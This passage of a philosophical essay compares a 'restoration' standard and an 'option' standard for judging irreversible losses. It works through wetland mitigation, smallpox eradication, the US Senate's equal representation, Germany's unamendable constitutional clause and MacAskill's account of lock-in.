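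Builders who destroy a wetland can often compensate by restoring or creating another one elsewhere. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) uses data from 124 studies to compare 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands. Water levels and flooding seemed to recover immediately, though no study had followed them for more than about 15 years. Vertebrates took about five years to reach levels similar to those in the reference wetlands, and plants took about thirty.

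Biological structure, such as the number and abundance of species, averaged only 77% of the reference level after a century. Biogeochemical functions, such as storing carbon and nitrogen, averaged 74% after 50 to 100 years. These figures are rough because they come from three and seven wetlands respectively. If the 77% and 74% were exact, a regulator who accepted a shortfall of up to 25% would pass the wetlands for structure but fail them for function.

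Moreno-Mateos and colleagues could not tell whether the wetlands were recovering slowly or had settled into a different state. This matters for the restoration standard because a slowly recovering wetland might meet it if the planner allows enough time, while one in a different state might never do so. The standard's reference point is also less fixed in practice, because the study compared the restored wetlands with less disturbed wetlands that existed at the same time, rather than with their own past states.

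Replacing a wetland elsewhere also raises the question of scale. The total area of marsh across a county may stay the same even though the old site is now a car park. Buhr and colleagues found that about 88% of the articles they analysed made the spatial scale clear, explicitly or through the research design, so researchers are more careful about scale than about definitions.

The San Onofre nuclear power station in California shows how far a replacement can be from what people lost. Its operators had to build or substantially restore at least 150 acres of tidal wetland to partly compensate for an expected loss of adult fish along the southern Californian coast. They chose a lagoon in northern San Diego County. UC Santa Barbara's *2021 annual report SONGS wetland mitigation* reports that the lagoon underperformed on invertebrates, fish and support for the food chain.

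The lagoon can be at most part of a remedy under the restoration standard, because the old state was a coast with more fish. The result under the option standard depends on whose options are counted. People who live by the lagoon may have gained a place to watch birds, but people who fish far up the coast may have gained nothing.

The standards differ most over the wildlife itself. Boyer, Haltiner and colleagues (1996) spent five years evaluating two marshes that California's transport department had built in San Diego Bay, partly to support two endangered birds, the light-footed clapper rail and the California least tern. The birds can be among the features that a restoration test requires. Under the option standard, they count only through what people could do, such as watch or study them. Someone who thinks the birds matter for their own sake has a good reason to want more than the option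 standard.

### The eradication of smallpox

The more severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold authorised stocks of the virus. Canadian scientists have rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they ordered by post.

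Someone could therefore bring the virus back, but that would not restore the world of 1970. Many people were immune then, through vaccination or earlier infection, but countries have since stopped vaccinating everyone, so a release today would reach a much more vulnerable population. A partial restoration can thus be worse than both the old state and the present one, and a test that gave credit for each restored feature would not detect this.

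The restoration standard implies only that eradicating the disease would be hard to undo, not that it was wrong. Under this standard, destroying the two laboratories' stocks would still count as a further loss of correctability, even though few people could want the disease back. That loss would matter only if the stocks had some other use, such as testing vaccines.

The option standard gives a more sensible result for the eradication of smallpox. People who would have died of the disease are alive to make choices, and hardly anyone wants the option of catching it. But this result depends on valuing the options instead of just counting them. A plain count of what each person can do would treat a terrorist's acquiring a sample of the virus as a slight gain in freedom. The standard also has to account for the new power of anyone who could release the virus, since using that power would destroy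 other people's options.

### Two senators for every state

The United States Constitution gives each state two senators, so California, with about 39 million people, has as many as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000. Most amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

Correcting a mistake often means moving to an arrangement that has never existed, and the restoration standard does not measure whether people can do that. For example, critics of the US Senate want to change the rule that gives every state equal representation. Nothing physical prevents the country from restoring the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, but doing so would not give these critics the change they want, because the Articles also gave each state one vote in Congress.

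The option standard fits the case better, provided we say whose options we mean. All fifty states together could change the rule, but Californians can't, even if most Americans agree with them. The people of Wyoming are assured that nobody can take away their equal vote. A ranking of menus for "the American people" would hide these differences.

Germany's 1949 constitution contains a rule that is even harder to remove, which forbids any amendment that would affect the basic principles of human dignity, democracy or federalism. Lawmakers thereby lose the option of voting to end democracy, but later voters are more likely to keep the option of changing their government. The rule is a loss if we count only the current parliament's options, but it may be a considerable gain if we include those of later generations. It could also protect a mistake in how its drafters understood those principles.

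### Escape options that nobody uses

Both standards concern what people could do, but a society may be able to escape from a bad situation and never do so. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects to defining a "locked-in" society as one with no good way out, because this leaves out some of the central cases, where powerful people could change the society but won't.

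One alternative is to call a state locked in if it is very likely to last. Whether a state counts as locked in then also depends on how coarsely it is described. A pleasant society that kept changing for thousands of years would count if it were described only as "a pleasant society". MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature becomes locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and are much less uncertain afterwards. This definition concerns what will probably happen, whereas the two standards concern what is possible.

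Two regimes can have the same list of options but very different chances of staying in power. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of giving up power in each decade. Its chance of lasting 500 years is about 0.5%. If it instead uses each decade in power to strengthen its position, so that the chance halves every time, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never giving up power. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In both cases, the rulers could step down in any decade.

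Whether an unused option should count as a loss depends on why nobody uses it. A couple who are free to divorce but stay happily married for fifty years have lost nothing. If we counted an option as missing whenever people were unlikely to take it, a society that had thought carefully and settled on good laws would appear trapped.

In many of MacAskill's cases, however, only people who don't want change could bring it about. A dictator may have the option of allowing elections, but the subjects don't, so an assessment of the subjects' options would already show a loss. The same applies if everyone would rebel provided that others did, because no single person can choose a successful rebellion. Once we specify whose options we are assessing, much of what looks like unwillingness to leave is inability to leave.

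The case is harder when people have an option but something is wrong with how they choose. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses Regina and Willy, who have identical sets of options, but Willy cannot resist temptation and so seems less free. Forethought's essay suggests that a future dictator might rule over people designed to approve of the regime. The dictator would not need to watch or threaten them, so they might be formally free to vote the regime out but would never do so.

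Neither standard should treat a wish to stay as the same kind of loss as being unable to leave. If it did, an observer who disliked what people chose could always say that they weren't free to choose otherwise. But passing either test is little reassurance when those who benefit from people's contentment also produced it. An assessment should therefore report separately how likely people are to leave and who has shaped their wish to stay.

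People can also change what happens if nobody does anything. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

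An expiry date leaves people with the same two options, keeping the rule or dropping it, but the rule now lapses unless they renew it. That helps if they have kept a bad rule out of habit. It would not help the designed population, who would renew it. MacAskill also warns that rivals might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever a renewal was due.

### Combining the standards

It is natural to combine the two standards, since each protects something the other neglects. Sunstein thinks that the idea of paying to keep options open best fits climate change, while the idea of a distinctive loss best fits the extinction of species. A town could follow this division by listing a few irreplaceable things, such as its salmon and its graveyard. It would then approve a dam only if the town could restore everything on the list, within an agreed time and tolerance, and the dam left everyone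 with a sufficiently rich set of options.

This rule would block the dam that gave the town eight livelihoods and killed the salmon. It would also block a dam that spared the salmon and the graveyard but left people with nothing to do except graze sheep. It would let the town replace ordinary fields or old machinery even if it couldn't bring them back.

The combination is also somewhat harder to manipulate than either test alone, if the town uses one description for both. Describing the valley coarsely to make restoration look easy leaves the company fewer distinct options to count, while describing it finely to increase the count leaves more to restore. The company could still cheat by describing the river coarsely and the cannery finely, unless the town had fixed the description in advance.

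The rule doesn't settle who writes the list or whether people can change it. The town faces the same dilemma with a list of capabilities. If a simple majority can amend the list, a company that dominates one election can get the salmon removed from it, but if nobody can amend it, the list becomes a constitutional rule that the town may later need to correct.

Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* contains a similar tension. Its provisional conditions for viatopia include both keeping many futures possible and maintaining enough stability that people can't easily overturn the arrangements that allow good choices.

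The town could let a majority add something to the list but require two votes, twenty years apart, to remove it. That would protect the salmon from one bad election. But the list would tend to grow, and it might eventually prevent changes that the town badly needs. If the river began to flood every spring, the town would have to wait twenty years for permission to build a dam.
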